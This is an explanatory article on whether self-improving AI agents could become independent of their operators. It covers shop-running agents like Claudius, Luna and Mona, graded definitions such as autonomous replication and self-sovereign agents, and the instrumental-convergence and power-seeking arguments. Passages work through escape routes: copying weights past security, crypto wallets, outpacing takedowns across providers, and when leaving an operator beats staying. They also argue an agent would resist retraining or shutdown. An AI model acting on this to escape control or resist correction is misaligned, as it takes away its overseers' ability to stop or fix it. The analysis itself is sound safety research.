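# Self-improving AI systems and independence from their human operators

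## What AI systems depend on people for

AI systems run on computers that people own and electricity that people pay for, and people decide when to change a system, replace it or switch it off. A long-standing concern is that a system able to learn, look things up and obtain what it needs could stop needing those people and so escape their control. An AI system's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it or switch it off. Judging how far a system could get without its operator requires knowing what the operator supplies.

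### Models, weights and agents

The core of most current AI systems is a model, a program that takes in text (and often images or sound) and computes a continuation. Nearly all of a model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network affects the next. Training uses a very large number of examples to adjust these weights until the model produces good continuations. The trained weights are an ordinary computer file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and running it does not ordinarily change the file.

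A model alone gives an answer and stops. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a request, such as one for a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one such agent in unusual detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model's written instructions said that it owned a vending machine business, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, use email, talk with customers on the messaging platform Slack, set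 the checkout prices and keep notes. It needed the notes because a month of shopkeeping would produce more text than fits in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at one time.

The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and found suppliers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discount codes to customers who argued for them, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Andon Labs has since given newer agents larger businesses. Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, and Mona has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026.

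### Six dependencies

Claudius needed six things from people: hardware and electricity, money and accounts in someone's name, information and access rights, repair and replacement, improvement, and permission to run. An operator can withdraw some of these with effect within a second, but withdrawing others would take years to have a noticeable effect.

An AI agent that uses a large model depends on specialised chips in a data centre, where every step of its work requires new computation. Without that hardware or electricity, the agent stops immediately, even in the middle of a task. A power cut doesn't erase the model's weights or the agent's notes, which are kept in storage, so anyone who has both can restart the agent on other machines.

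The agent needs a trading balance to buy stock, and it needs somebody to pay for its computation. Providers usually bill for computation by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. If the trading balance runs out, the agent can still write messages but cannot buy anything. If nobody pays for the tokens, the agent stops running as soon as the provider closes the account.

Both kinds of money depend on a person or a company, because contracts and bank accounts need a holder whom the law recognises. For Luna's shop, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the agent a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address, internet access and a view through the security cameras, according to the trade outlet blooloop. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* noted that the law required a human notary. Luna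 also interviewed and chose two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reported that their legal employer is Andon Labs.

An AI system gets access to outside services through passwords and keys that people issue. If the operator revokes them, the model can still compute, but nothing it writes has any effect outside the machine. The operator also influences what the agent can find out about its own situation. Claudius's email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. Any plan Claudius made about its suppliers therefore relied on information its operators had arranged. Claudius also had a real web search, which reduces the operators' advantage but does not remove it.

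Andon Labs employees restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee set in the agent's instructions. If they had stopped, the shelves would have emptied within days while the agent kept placing orders. A data centre would decline much more slowly without repairs, because drives, fans and chips fail a few at a time. Without technicians to replace them and factories to make the spares, capacity would shrink over months and years.

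Unlike the other things an agent depends on people for, improvement is not needed to keep it running. Without it, the agent stays the same while suppliers, prices and its customers' tricks change. Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. To improve the agent for a second phase, people at Anthropic moved it to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it new tools.

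An operator who withdraws permission has to enforce that through something else on the list, by ending the process, closing an account or revoking a key. Claudius's operators could do all three. If an agent had machines, money and access from some other source, its operator could order it to stop but couldn't enforce the order.

### Autonomy and independence

Autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction. Independence means being able to keep running after the operator stops supplying resources or consent. An agent can be highly autonomous without having any independence, and Mona is almost a pure example of this.

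Andon Labs gave Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café and work out the operational details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the agent arranged electricity and internet connections, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas prepare the orders and take instructions from the agent over Slack. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days token costs matched or exceeded revenue, leaving nothing for food or wages.

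If Andon Labs stopped paying for the model, the provider would suspend the account. The agent would then stop working, even though it had managed the business for days without human instruction, and the baristas would have no manager.

Profit alone would not make Mona independent either, since a company would still hold the account where the money went and could close it. A program also doesn't need much intelligence to become independent of its operator. A computer worm, a simple program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to another, can keep spreading long after its author wants it to stop. But it still depends on other people's machines and electricity, which is one reason researchers treat independence as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property.

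### Three kinds of self-improvement

An AI system that improves its own abilities reduces one of the six dependencies. But self-improvement covers three activities, which differ in what changes and in what the system needs to change it.

Keeping memories is the most modest form of self-improvement. The agent writes notes and reads them later, and its weights do not change. This requires only storage, but it fails whenever the agent does not consult the right note. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself. Another agent, Mona, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that once the record of an old order had dropped out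 of the context window, the agent had no trace of having placed it.

An agent can also rewrite its own tools and its prompts, the written instructions given to the model. Tools are ordinary code and prompts are text, and current models write both well. Apart from switching models, Anthropic's staff made this kind of change to Claudius between the two phases. An agent with permission to edit its own files and a measure of success to test against could make such changes without them. The model's weights would stay the same, so the agent could improve only as far as better tools and prompts allow. That improvement may be considerable, since Anthropic thought many of Claudius's mistakes very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools.

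Helping to train a successor is a deeper form of self-improvement because it produces new weights, although they belong to a different model. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites a narrow early example, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned from millions of games against itself, without studying human games, and beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. However, people had written its learning procedure, and a game of Go has a clear winner, while research on general-purpose models has no equally clear measure of success. At the end of 2025, people were still setting the goals, designing the experiments and deciding which changes counted as progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the stage reached that October as "AI that improves bits of the next AI,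 with increasing autonomy". AI's share of the work has grown quickly since. Training a leading model also takes far more compute (processing hardware and running time) than running one, and so far that compute belongs to companies and governments.

Improving itself does not give an AI system the money to pay for electricity. Self-improvement affects independence indirectly, because a more able agent may be better at earning money, getting access or finding machines, and so at replacing the other things that people supply.

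### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry that machines could escape human control is about as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. In another talk from about the same time, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, he said, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He did not explain why people would no longer be able to turn off the power. Historians disagree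 about how much of this was irony, but later writers have taken the steps of the argument seriously.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason why the switch might not help. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that people can intervene in a machine's operation at any time because they made it. His evidence was a checkers program developed by IBM. The program reviewed records of past games, worked out which weighting of factors such as pieces and mobility went with winning, and used the new weighting in later play. After 10 to 20 hours of learning this way, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

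Wiener argued that people who can unplug a machine may still not know when to do it, because they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react, and to a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He therefore advised being quite sure, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that the purpose put into it is the one we really want. He also argued more generally, from slavery, that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The bottle factory's owner loses control even though the factory needs no such intelligence and depends on him for everything it uses.

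I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one (Good, 1962). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) developed this idea into a short argument, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

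Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also called it the last invention that people would ever have to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening claim and the condition. Good's assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and in an unpublished statement from 1998 Good wrote that he suspected such a machine would lead to human extinction. He had also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

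Good's definition covers intellectual work, which includes designing a better machine, but his argument leaves out the factories, materials and money needed to build and power one. An intelligence explosion would still depend on people for those things, unless the machines could get them some other way.

People disagree about three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether AI systems will seek independence. Anthropic, writing about its shop, thought that more intelligent and autonomous systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight"; sceptics reply that a machine has no such drive unless people build it in. The second is whether a system that sought independence could achieve it, which would require replacing the money, machines and repairs that people provide, as well as their work on improving the system. The third is whether people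 could stop such a system, and whether they would know in time that they had to. For example, someone may expect AI systems to seek independence but think that their need for chip factories and power stations will keep it out of reach for decades. People who doubt that AI systems will seek independence may still worry that humans will give them control of the accounts anyway.

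## How independence is defined and graded

Independence comes in degrees, so anyone testing for it has to decide how much counts. An agent that rents a server with money it has earned no longer needs its operator, but it still needs the people who run the server, the power station and the chip factory. Four definitions cover most of the range from that agent to a machine civilisation that needs no humans: autonomous replication and adaptation, the self-sovereign agent, the Autonomous AI Scale and the self-sufficient AI population.

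### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The idea entered AI testing through the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose team later became the testing organisation METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named it autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

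- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online
- turn that income, or anything else it has obtained, into more computing power
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an ability, so a model can have it while its operator still controls everything it runs on. The tests also measured ability, so passing one would show that a system could replicate, but not that it would try. When a model refused an unethical step, a human overseer edited the refusal and let the run continue. In one run, the agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login, and the overseers overrode ten refusals, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions.

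Under this definition, a system can count as capable of ARA even if it could never copy its own weights out of its developer's data centre, because someone else might steal or leak them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since added this kind of escape to its tests. The replication tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* include moving a model's weights to another server past security measures, as well as opening a cloud account and passing a simple identity check with a fabricated ID.

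Kinniment and colleagues tested for ARA indirectly, using 12 tasks that they considered easier, among them finding a password in a file system, setting up a Bitcoin wallet and retraining a small model to handle longer texts. For most tasks they gave the agent accounts that it would otherwise have had to open. An agent capable of ARA should manage nearly all 12, so failing many of them is good evidence against ARA, but passing them all would not prove it. The agents of 2023 managed only the easiest. Success at one component of ARA proves even less. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports copying from start to finish, but a system that can copy itself may still be unable to pay for the next machine.

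Crossing the threshold makes safety testing harder. A developer can roughly estimate the limits of what one model can do in a week on known hardware. Once copies spread outside human control, the developer has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do over years, as they spend their earnings on more copies and perhaps on training better successors.

### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a situation an agent is in, whereas ARA is an ability. A self-sovereign agent works without real-time human oversight. It obtains and spends enough resources to keep itself running with no fixed human sponsor. It can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and it changes its strategies and tools when conditions change.

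This does not require the agent to seek independence. Qu and colleagues assume that it pursues a goal its developer chose, such as earning revenue, and never rewrites that goal. The developer might launch it for profit or as an open-ended experiment, then lose interest without arranging for it to stop, so it would keep running.

They grade the approach to this state in four levels:

- **Level 1.** A sponsor supplies the accounts and the compute. Ending the process or revoking the credentials stops the agent. Mona, the agent that manages the Stockholm café, is at this level.
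- **Level 2.** The agent holds its own money and covers its own costs, but it runs on one host or through one account. Closing that account stops it, however much money it has.
- **Level 3.** The agent can set up new copies of itself through cloud services and pass on its keys, rules and memory, so that losing any one machine no longer matters.
- **Level 4.** The agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code, testing each change and undoing those that make things worse.

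To reach level 2, a system needs a way to hold money without being a legal person. A cryptocurrency wallet provides one, since whoever has the key controls the funds, and some sellers of cloud computing and model access accept cryptocurrency. If all the copies draw on a wallet that the developer set up, the developer can halt them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer has neither control nor income. An intermediate arrangement works like a tax, with each copy keeping a private balance and passing part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If so, developers could halt at least some early agents by withdrawing their funds.

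### Breaking even and outrunning removal

Two inequalities mark the steps to levels 2 and 3. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its running costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

A small drop in the share of jobs that clients accept can turn an agent's profit into a loss. Suppose an agent attempts four freelance jobs a day at $100 each, and clients accept one in five. Its expected revenue is $80 a day. It spends $40 on inference, $5 on tools, $10 on servers, $1 on transaction fees and $14 on retries, for a total of $70, which leaves a profit of $10. If clients accept only 15 per cent of the jobs, expected revenue falls to $60 and the agent loses $10 a day. Even at 20 per cent,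 clients reject all four jobs on about two days in five, and the agent still owes $70 on each of those days. An agent that breaks even on average can therefore go bankrupt unless it keeps a reserve.

The condition for level 3 compares two rates. A family of copies persists when new copies appear faster than people remove old ones:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each copy makes one new copy every 5 days. If copies last 4 days on average, each makes 0.8 copies in its lifetime, and the population dies out. If they last 8 days, each makes 1.6, and the population grows by 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075 copies per copy per day, doubling in about 9 days. Defenders can stop this growth without finding every copy, as long as they find copies in less than 5 days on average.

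Growth on average does not guarantee survival either. If copying and removal happen at random at those rates, a family that starts from a single copy has a 0.125/0.2, or 62.5 per cent, chance of dying out. For a family that starts from ten copies, the chance is only about 1 per cent, so removing the first few copies is far more effective than removing the same number later. This calculation treats each removal as a separate event, but a cloud provider that learns to recognise the agent's software could delete all the copies it hosts in one afternoon. An agent therefore has good reason to spread across several providers.

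The two conditions constrain each other when the agent pays for its own computing. The freelancing agent saves $50 in 5 days, so it can make a copy every 5 days only if setting one up costs no more than $50. But an agent could also take machines without paying for them, as a computer worm does, and meet the copying condition without earning any money. The four levels are therefore one possible route, and a system that steals its compute could reach the persistence of level 3 without passing through level 2.

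### The Autonomous AI Scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) borrows from a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Its Autonomous AI Scale (AAI) scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores into one index. This kind of average multiplies the scores, so a zero on any axis with a nonzero weight makes the whole index zero, however high the other scores are.

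The scale measures self-improvement as the gain in the index per unit of resources spent. If an agent's index rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while it spends $3,000 (invented numbers), its rate is 0.01 per $1,000. For the self-revision axis, the tester compares the revised system with a frozen copy, in case the tests have become easier. In Chojecki's example, an agent gives itself a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so the agent gets credit for 0.04 of its 0.06 gain. The tester then reduces that credit according to how much people helped to propose, carry out and check the change.

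Two further tests, which Chojecki calls closure properties, come closer to measuring independence. A system has maintenance closure if it keeps most of its original index for a set time (by default, 80 per cent for seven days) while websites and software libraries change and no human repairs anything. It has expansion closure if it finds and adopts a new kind of tool that measurably improves its results, and the improvement disappears when the tester disables the tool.

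The levels start with fixed automation (AAI-0) and tool-using agents that do not revise themselves (AAI-1). AAI-2 requires maintenance closure and a week of continuous self-improvement in at least one domain. AAI-3, which Chojecki nicknames "Baby AGI" (artificial general intelligence), adds expansion closure and improvement in several domains. A system at AAI-4 matches human professionals in every family of tasks, and one at AAI-5, or superintelligence, outperforms teams of experts. Chojecki describes the benchmark that would produce these scores but does not release it, and illustrates the scale with synthetic numbers. One example agent has a zero for self-revision and an index of 0.40, although the formula would give it an index of zero.

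Chojecki also offers a theorem that looks like a proof of Good's intelligence explosion. Under six assumptions, any agent at AAI-3 will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5 after spending a finite amount of resources. The agent's self-improvement rate must keep climbing towards its maximum at no less than a given pace, and its spending rate must never fall below some minimum. Each axis still short of its threshold must rise by at least a fixed amount per unit spent. The agent must keep passing both closure tests, and it must keep adding tools and revising itself. Wherever its margin over human experts is still too small, that margin must grow by at least a fixed amount per unit spent.

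The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumptions of fixed minimum growth. The default autonomy threshold is 0.75 for AAI-3 and 0.90 for AAI-4. If the score rises by at least 0.01 per unit spent, it covers the gap in at most 15 units, and the proof for each axis is just this division. People who doubt that self-improvement leads to superintelligence expect the gains to shrink. Suppose an agent starts at 0.75 and the first unit adds 0.06, the second 0.03, and so on, halving each time. The score never exceeds 0.87, however much the agent spends. The theorem excludes this case by assumption and gives no evidence that real systems avoid it.

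The assumption about the self-improvement rate has a different fault, which is that no system could meet it as written. Chojecki rescales the rate so that it always stays below 1. Write k for this rescaled rate and s for the resources spent. The assumption is that, from AAI-3 onwards,

dk/ds ≥ a(1 − k)^β, with a > 0 and 0 < β < 1

Under this rule, the gap between k and 1 closes after finite spending. With a = 0.1, β = 0.5 and a starting rate of 0.36, it closes within 16 units. This is impossible if k is always below 1. The index also has a ceiling, so no agent can keep gaining points per dollar at a rising rate forever. Applying the rule only until the agent reaches its thresholds would repair the theorem, and the result would then depend on the assumed minimum growth.

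Even the repaired theorem would show little about independence. It assumes that resources keep arriving but does not specify who provides them, so a company could pay for every step from AAI-3 to superintelligence. The economic axis has the same gap because it divides acceptable tasks per hour by hourly cost, which measures how cheaply an agent works but not whether it keeps the money it earns.

### The self-sufficient AI population

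In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a far more demanding milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She offered it as a more concrete forecasting target than artificial general intelligence, and thinks it is more likely than not to be reached within ten years.

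The AI population would first have to stay powered, which means repairing and eventually replacing the power grid, the buildings and the machines inside them. It would also have to grow. More efficient software might fit more copies onto existing chips for a while, but once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, the AI systems would need substitutes for scarce materials, defences against geomagnetic storms, and ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

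Skill alone would not be enough to meet the definition. If people still built and maintained power stations by hand, an AI system that knew how to do the work might lack the robots to do it once the people were gone. Cotra sees it as an advantage that the definition depends on deployment. This also makes the milestone hard to spot, and she expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody can be sure how replaceable they are.

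One way to deal with that uncertainty is to grade self-sufficiency by how many people an AI population still needs and how skilled they must be. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, consider a population that depends on unskilled workers who wear head cameras and take directions from the AI through earpieces. Cotra suggests a thousand such workers might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world.

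In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra graded automation by what would happen to output in a sector if the people left. Today, output would fall by 100 per cent in every major sector. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra applies these grades separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else that AI systems run on.

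Her farming example shows why the share of work that machines do is a poor measure of their independence. Removing all farm machinery would probably cut harvests by well over 90 per cent, but without people there would be no harvest at all, because people have to drive the tractors. The same caution applies to figures for how much of a company's work AI does.

Adequacy in AI production still falls short of self-sufficiency. To use invented numbers again, if a fifth of all chips wear out each year and the machines can replace only a twentieth of the total without human help, the population shrinks by about 15 per cent a year. The copying-versus-removal condition applies here too, but the removal comes from wear and tear instead of people deleting copies.

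### Which dependencies each definition removes

The table compares the definitions with the six things that people supply to an AI system. For the two graded definitions, it uses AAI-4 and level 4 of the self-sovereign agent.

| Does the system stop needing people for this? | ARA | Self-sovereign agent | Autonomous AI Scale | Self-sufficient AI population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and electricity | Not the operator, but other people | Not the operator, but cloud providers | No | Yes |
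| Money and accounts | Yes | Yes, with its own wallet | No | Yes |
| Information and access | Partly; it may start from leaked or stolen weights | Partly; it may buy access to another company's model | Partly; it finds and adopts new tools | Yes |
| Repair and replacement | No | No | Software only | Yes |
| Improvement | Partly | Partly; strategies, tools and code | Largely | Yes |
| Permission to run | Yes, once copies run elsewhere | Yes, as far as any single actor is concerned | No | Not necessarily, while people are alive |

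Cotra's definition, in the last row, requires the most of a system's machinery but does not require the system to be free of human control. For example, robots could run mines, chip plants and power stations without human labour, on behalf of companies whose AI systems shut down whenever the owners tell them to. These systems would meet Cotra's definition because they would carry on if everyone died. They would not be self-sovereign, because the owners would control the money and could shut them down.

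Mismatches also occur in the other direction. An agent that pays for access to other companies' models, and can change supplier if one cuts it off, could qualify as self-sovereign but would fail ARA if it could not install a model of its own. A research system at AAI-3 that improves itself every week while its company pays the bills is at level 1 on the scale of Qu and colleagues.

Which definition to use therefore depends on the risk in question. ARA suits a developer deciding how closely to guard a model's weights, because it concerns what the model could do if someone stole them. The self-sovereign agent suits police, courts and cloud companies, who may have to deal with fraud by software that has no owner to sue. The AAI measures are relevant to the fear that AI will improve faster than people can follow, which could happen entirely on a company's own machines.

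Cotra's definition suits concerns about extinction, since AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop running. It would be a poor warning sign of loss of control in general. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for essential physical work.

Agents can also go rogue without meeting any of the definitions. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes the agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as rogue but "not truly sovereign". They did not copy their weights or look for other compute, so cutting off the machines they were using would have stopped them.

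## The view that capable systems will seek resources and independence

The best-known argument that AI systems will seek independence starts from the observation that money, information, computing power and time help with almost any task. A system that plans well enough would therefore have reason to secure these resources and to keep its operator from taking them away, even if nobody built a wish for independence into it. Securing and keeping them would be instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal.

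### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which described several "drives" that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design. He defined these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he left open that careful designers could remove them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A more efficient algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change could alter its goal, so it first needs an accurate model of its own workings and a clear statement of that goal. Omohundro doubted that people could prevent self-improvement by blocking the robot's access to its own code, because a capable system would treat the block as another obstacle and might write a second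 program to do what it could not do itself.

He expected the clear statement to be a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will spend time and energy travelling in circles and never end up better off by its own standards. A theorem in economics shows that an agent without such weaknesses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competitors expose only the weaknesses they happen to exploit, but a system that can inspect itself could look for all of them.

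Such an agent would protect its utility function. If someone changed the chess robot so that it also played checkers, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its current standard. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or adopt a desire for revenge and make it known to deter attackers. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that a very poor agent might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals.

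Self-protection and the pursuit of resources follow in the same way. A chess robot cannot play if someone switches it off, and it can play more if it has more energy, matter and time. It does not need to fear death to act this way. The argument assumes that its goal is about actual games of chess, because a robot built to maximise the number in its own win counter could raise that number directly.

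### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument with more qualifications. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This blocks the hope that a very intelligent machine would automatically care about people, but it also seems to make such machines unpredictable. His instrumental convergence thesis restores some predictability, and the reasoning has four steps:

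1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future, and it chooses actions by their expected effect on that goal.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, the same few things raise the chance of success: continued operation, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this.
4. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things.

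Step 1 excludes systems that plan no further than their next answer. Even for long-range planners, Bostrom thought preserving the goal mattered more than preserving the agent. Software can make exact copies of itself, so a program has little reason to protect one running copy if another with the same goal will carry on the work. In that case, it might accept shutdown but still resist retraining, which could change its goal.

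Bostrom also qualified step 2. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming cleverer. He compared such an agent to the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. New technology takes effort to develop and learn. Agents that lack easy ways of getting resources, or that compete with equals, may find that accumulating more is not worth the effort. His strongest prediction, that an agent will acquire resources without limit, concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. Even if its goal were to make just 32 paperclips, it could keep using extra resources to check that there were 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued more.

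Neither version shows that an agent would try to leave its operator, who is often its best source of resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if the operator keeps supporting it, and a 20 per cent chance that the operator will shut it down first. Staying gives it a 72 per cent chance of success. If it tries to leave, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting away and, if it does, a 95 per cent chance of success. A failed attempt ends in shutdown. Leaving therefore gives it a 47.5 per cent chance of success, so it stays. If its chance of getting away rises above about 76 per cent, it does better by leaving, even though its goal has not changed.

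Bostrom warned that if an agent cooperates because cooperation serves its goal, it would change its behaviour as soon as something else served the goal better. On this view, independence becomes attractive when an operator's support is unreliable and the agent can replace that support.

### The power-seeking theorem

Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have replied that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) tested that expectation mathematically in a setting without instincts. It used a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy selects an action in every state, and it is optimal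 if no other policy collects more reward.

Suppose an agent can choose "off", which shuts it down permanently, or "on", which lets it settle permanently in outcome A, B or C. If it maximises its long-run average reward, it will choose whichever of the four outcomes has the highest value. If the four values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent will choose "on" three times in four.

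In the theorem, power is how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4. Choosing "on" therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

The result holds for any four values, not only values drawn at random. With 10, 6, 3 and 1, for example, there are 24 ways to assign the values to the four outcomes, and 18 of these put the 10 on the "on" side. In general, whenever shutdown has the highest value, swapping its value with A's produces an assignment under which "on" is best. Every assignment that favours shutdown thus has a partner that favours staying on, so shutdown can never be best in a majority of assignments.

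Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent choosing between two options takes the one that keeps more long-run outcomes open. The proof applies to any finite environment in which the long-run outcomes of one option include a copy of those of the other, provided the two sets do not overlap. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one fixed "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. An optimal player therefore avoids immediate death for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

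### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real systems observe only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. The result about shutdown also concerns agents that give the distant future as much weight as the present. If the agent in the example cared only about the next step, it would compare the value of shutdown with that of the junction, and each would be higher half the time.

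"Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted once, but designers do not choose a rearrangement at random. For example, a designer who gives shutdown the value 10 gets an agent that switches itself off. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one without bad incentives.

The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the model treats as distinct. The example counts shutdown as one outcome. If the agent could shut down after leaving its work in any of five conditions, and the reward function distinguished them, only three of the eight outcomes would require it to stay on. The best outcome would then be one of those three 37.5 per cent of the time.

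The most powerful position is also not always worth visiting. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one move can lead to any of three final outcomes and the other to only two of them. The first move leads to more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. When the best outcome is one that both moves can reach, the route through the more powerful position is longer. Turner and colleagues stated that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

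### From optimal policies to trained models

Later work removed some of these conditions. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extended the analysis of power to slightly suboptimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* then dropped the requirement of near-optimal behaviour. Its condition is that changing the goal given to a decision procedure can redirect its choices. This covers agents that settle for a good enough result and agents that sample a few plans and pick the best.

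This makes the result broader, but also shows that little of it depends on intelligence. An agent that picked one of the four outcomes at random would also stay on three times out of four. The figure comes from counting the outcomes in which the agent stays on and those in which it is switched off, and does not measure how hard an agent would resist an operator's attempt to switch it off.

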